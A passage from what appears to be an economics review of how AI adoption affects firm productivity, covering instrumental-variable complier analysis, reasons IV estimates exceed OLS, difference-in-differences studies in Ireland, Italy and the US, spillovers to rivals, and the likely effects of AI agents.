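Suppose that 60% of the firms in the fibre-line example are small, and that the line raises adoption by 12 percentage points among small firms and 7 among large ones. The overall first stage is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 = 10 points. The first stage for small firms is 12 / 10 = 1.2 times the overall one, so 60% × 1.2 = 72% of compliers are small.

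McElheran and colleagues applied this to the plants in their sample, counting a plant as an adopter if it scored above the median on the AI index. Compliers made up about 3% of the sample.

| Trait | Likelihood among compliers, relative to the average plant |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a multi-plant firm | 1.42 |
| Makes all its sales through e-commerce | 1.33 |
| Spends more than the median on cloud computing | 1.23 |
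| Shares a site with the firm's headquarters | 0.52 |
| Is highly digitised | 0.40 |

McElheran and colleagues interpret the compliers as plants that had good reasons to try AI but poor data to train it on and little support from head office, which could explain large early losses. This profile also fits their finding that the instrument did not affect AI use at single-plant firms. If every complier belongs to a multi-plant firm, a ratio of 1.42 implies that 70% of all plants belong to such firms, which is consistent with the sample, where most plants do.

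However, the 3% figure is a reason to doubt the size of the estimate. If those plants alone produced the difference of −0.064 in log value added per worker, their own log value added per worker fell by an average of 0.064 / 0.03 = 2.1, a loss of almost 90%. Plants that used more AI without crossing the median could account for part of the difference, but the loss left for the 3% to explain would still be hard to believe.

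The other instruments affect adoption at different firms. University ties matter most to companies that struggle to hire AI staff elsewhere. In Turkey, better connections mainly raised adoption among small and medium-sized firms, so that estimate is a poor guide to the large firms where Turkish AI use is concentrated. An instrument for generative AI would probably affect yet another group, because generative AI's spread in Turkey depended more on skills than on firm size. Bilgin and Ottaviano also found that Turkish firms tended to adopt generative AI first and add other kinds later.

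### Why an instrumented estimate exceeds OLS

The instrumental-variable estimate is about 60% larger than the OLS estimate for sales in Babina and colleagues' study, and about 30% larger in Hampole and colleagues' study. For total factor productivity at manufacturing plants, it is 44 times the OLS estimate. Measurement error, larger effects among compliers, a failed exclusion restriction and selective reporting can all produce such gaps, and each leaves different evidence.

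Random error in the AI measure shrinks the OLS estimate by the same proportion for every outcome, so the ratio of the instrumented estimate to OLS should be similar across outcomes. For Babina and colleagues, the ratio is 1.6 for sales, 1.8 for employment and 1.6 for market value, which would fit if around 40% of the variation in measured AI staff were noise. But a regional boom that lifted all three outcomes could also produce this pattern.

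Measurement error alone does not explain the gap between the OLS and instrumented estimates for manufacturing. To explain the gap in total factor productivity, about 98% of the variation in the AI index would have to be noise, yet the index is much higher at plants whose managers said AI was widely used. Noise alone would also not turn a large loss into a small gain, but for profits the instrumented estimate is a loss of $11.3 million and the OLS estimate is a gain of $82,000 that is not statistically different from zero.

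Larger effects among compliers are plausible when something other than low expected gains kept those firms from adopting AI. For example, a slow internet connection may have held back a small firm that had a lot to gain. Without such obstacles, the firms with the most to gain usually adopt on their own, so compliers should gain less than other adopters. To check whether firm type explains the gap between the IV and OLS estimates, a researcher can run OLS separately for each type and weight the results by that type's share of compliers. If OLS gives 0.05 for large firms and 0.15 for small ones, and 80% of compliers are small, the weighted figure is 0.13. Any remaining gap between that figure and the IV estimate must have another source, such as firm traits the data do not record.

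McElheran and colleagues cite a field experiment in Indian manufacturing to show that effects as large as their estimated 44% loss are possible. In that experiment, a one-standard-deviation improvement in management raised total factor productivity by 60%.

A failed exclusion restriction can show up in comparisons between groups of plants. If AI caused the losses, the productivity gap should be widest where the instrument moved AI use the most. The first stage was 0.136 at continuous-flow plants, which make few products in large volumes, and 0.083 across all plants. Multiplying each first stage by its estimate gives productivity gaps of −0.054 at continuous-flow plants and −0.064 across all plants. The instrument moved AI use 64% more at continuous-flow plants, but the gap was no wider there. McElheran and colleagues' explanation is that AI suits stable production, so these plants lost less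 from it. A direct effect of the instrument on productivity would produce the same pattern, and the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the two explanations.

Selective reporting can make published instrumented estimates larger than OLS estimates even when every instrument is valid. Suppose the true effect on log sales is 0.195, the OLS estimate, and the instrumented estimate has a standard error of 0.152, as in Babina and colleagues' regression with state controls. Only estimates above 0.30 would be statistically significant. About a quarter of samples would produce such estimates, which would average 0.39, twice the true effect. If the other three-quarters stayed unpublished, readers would conclude that OLS understates the gains from AI. When reporting is selective, less precise studies usually report larger effects, but there are still too few instrumented studies of AI to check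 for this pattern. Trials registered in advance, like those in Chile and the UK, are the best protection against selective reporting.

Babina et al. and Hampole et al. also suggest that firms with weaker growth prospects invest more in AI, which would bias OLS estimates downwards. Recent UK evidence offers little support for this. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) found that productivity was distributed almost identically among UK firms with and without AI. *Firm Data on AI* found that UK firms with higher productivity, and those with faster productivity growth in 2025, were more likely to use AI. Selection may have worked differently among US listed companies a decade ago, but a downward bias cannot be assumed.

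### What designs without an instrument find

Other researchers compare how adopters and similar non-adopters change over time. If the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI adoption, this comparison gives the average effect on all adopters, including always-takers. This estimate can differ from an instrumented one even when both are right.

*Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) followed Irish firms from 2013 to 2024 and found that the average gains were small, delayed and short-lived. Gains were larger, quicker and more lasting at firms that used AI for marketing, administration or IT security, and at those that automated workflows. An earlier Irish study, *Does artificial intelligence enhance firm productivity?* (2024), used differences in adoption between industries as an instrument. Its data cover only 2020 and 2021, too short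 a period to capture gains that arrive late. Other differences between the industries could also bias its estimate.

Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, linked a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 50 employees to their accounts and payroll records. About 11% of firms had adopted AI by the third quarter of 2024. Labour productivity and profitability rose at adopters. Total employment did not change detectably, but white-collar jobs increased and blue-collar jobs fell. The survey question gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so some of the measured gain may come from those technologies.

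Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used a language model to find listed companies that described deploying AI on their earnings calls in two consecutive quarters. They matched 1,296 of these with similar companies that never met this test. Before the fourth quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, adopters' revenue per employee grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than that of their matches. From then on it grew about 1.6 points faster, though that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Employment growth slowed by about 0.7 points. When the researchers kept only the clearest cases of adoption, the estimated falls in revenue and employment growth over the whole period roughly doubled, which suggests that misclassified firms had diluted them. The stricter rule also halved the sample, so the remaining firms may differ from the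 original group.

Executives report even smaller gains. In *Firm Data on AI*, a survey conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, 89% said AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. The average effect was +0.29%. If the 69% of firms that used AI account for all of it, the gain per adopting firm is about 0.4%, a tenth of the European estimate. The average is approximate because the researchers counted every effect below 5% as 2.5% and every larger one as 7.5%. Executives also have to guess how their firm would have done without AI. But US executives in Baslandze and colleagues' survey perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure, so managers do not generally underrate AI.

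### When a firm's gain is a rival's loss

Suppose two firms each sell $100 million a year. One adopts AI and its sales rise to $110 million, but $6 million of the increase comes from customers of the other, whose sales fall to $94 million. Comparing their sales growth gives an effect of 16%. Applying that effect to the half of firms that adopted would predict an 8% rise in total sales, but total sales rise only 2%, from $200 million to $204 million.

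Babina and colleagues found faster growth in industries with more AI staff, but this does not show how much business adopters took from rivals. Their industry totals cover only listed companies, so sales taken from unlisted rivals would look like industry growth. They also found that industries became more concentrated as they invested in AI, which is consistent with large companies winning customers from small ones.

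Spillovers can also be positive. McElheran and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use at a firm's other plants raised a plant's value added per worker by about 40%. If so, comparing plants within a firm would miss part of the benefit. This estimate uses the same survey answer as an instrument as the estimate of a 44% loss does, so it has the same weaknesses.

Ropele and Tagliabracci found that AI adopters expected to raise their prices by less than other firms did. If adopters pass on their savings, customers gain, but the adopters' revenue per employee rises by less than their output per employee. Aldasoro and colleagues compare their 4% estimate with macroeconomic forecasts, including one of 0.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, but acknowledge that the comparison is not straightforward. An economy-wide estimate has to include the effects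 of adoption on prices and on firms that do not adopt, which a comparison between firms does not measure.

### From predictive AI and chatbots to agents

By late 2026 firms also use agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision. No estimate in the table isolates their effect. The closest evidence on whether results carry over from one generation of AI to the next comes from Rice and Guerrini, who found that the estimated effect changed sign after ChatGPT's release. Better technology could explain the change, but so could the time since adoption. Companies that adopted between 2018 and 2022 contribute their first quarters of use to the earlier period and their later quarters to the second. If adopters usually lose at first and recover afterwards, the sign could have changed without any improvement in AI.

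The effects of AI agents are unlikely to be the same size as the older estimates. Predictive AI mostly needed specialists, and the early chatbots left a person to read and use each answer. An agent that finishes a task could save much more labour, but its mistakes could cost more because nobody checks each step. In Ireland, the quick gains from older workflow software, which follows fixed rules, were among those that lasted, which suggests that agents could also bring quick gains. But agents could also cause losses like those at McElheran and colleagues' older plants, because handing over whole tasks may disrupt even more of the working practices that those plants gave up.

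The compliers will also be different, because many firms that needed a push to adopt AI in 2021 now use it without one. Among UK firms, adoption rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year, according to *Firm Data on AI*. The firms that still need a push may have less to gain. Agyekum's method of estimating the gain separately at each level of adoption could show whether they do.

The comparison group has also changed. In 2021 it usually consisted of plants with no AI, but by January 2026, 41% of firms in the executive survey used language models to produce text. A study that uses an instrument for agent adoption would therefore often estimate the extra gain from agents over chatbots. Interpreting that estimate requires knowing what each firm used before, which a yes-or-no survey question about AI use does not record.
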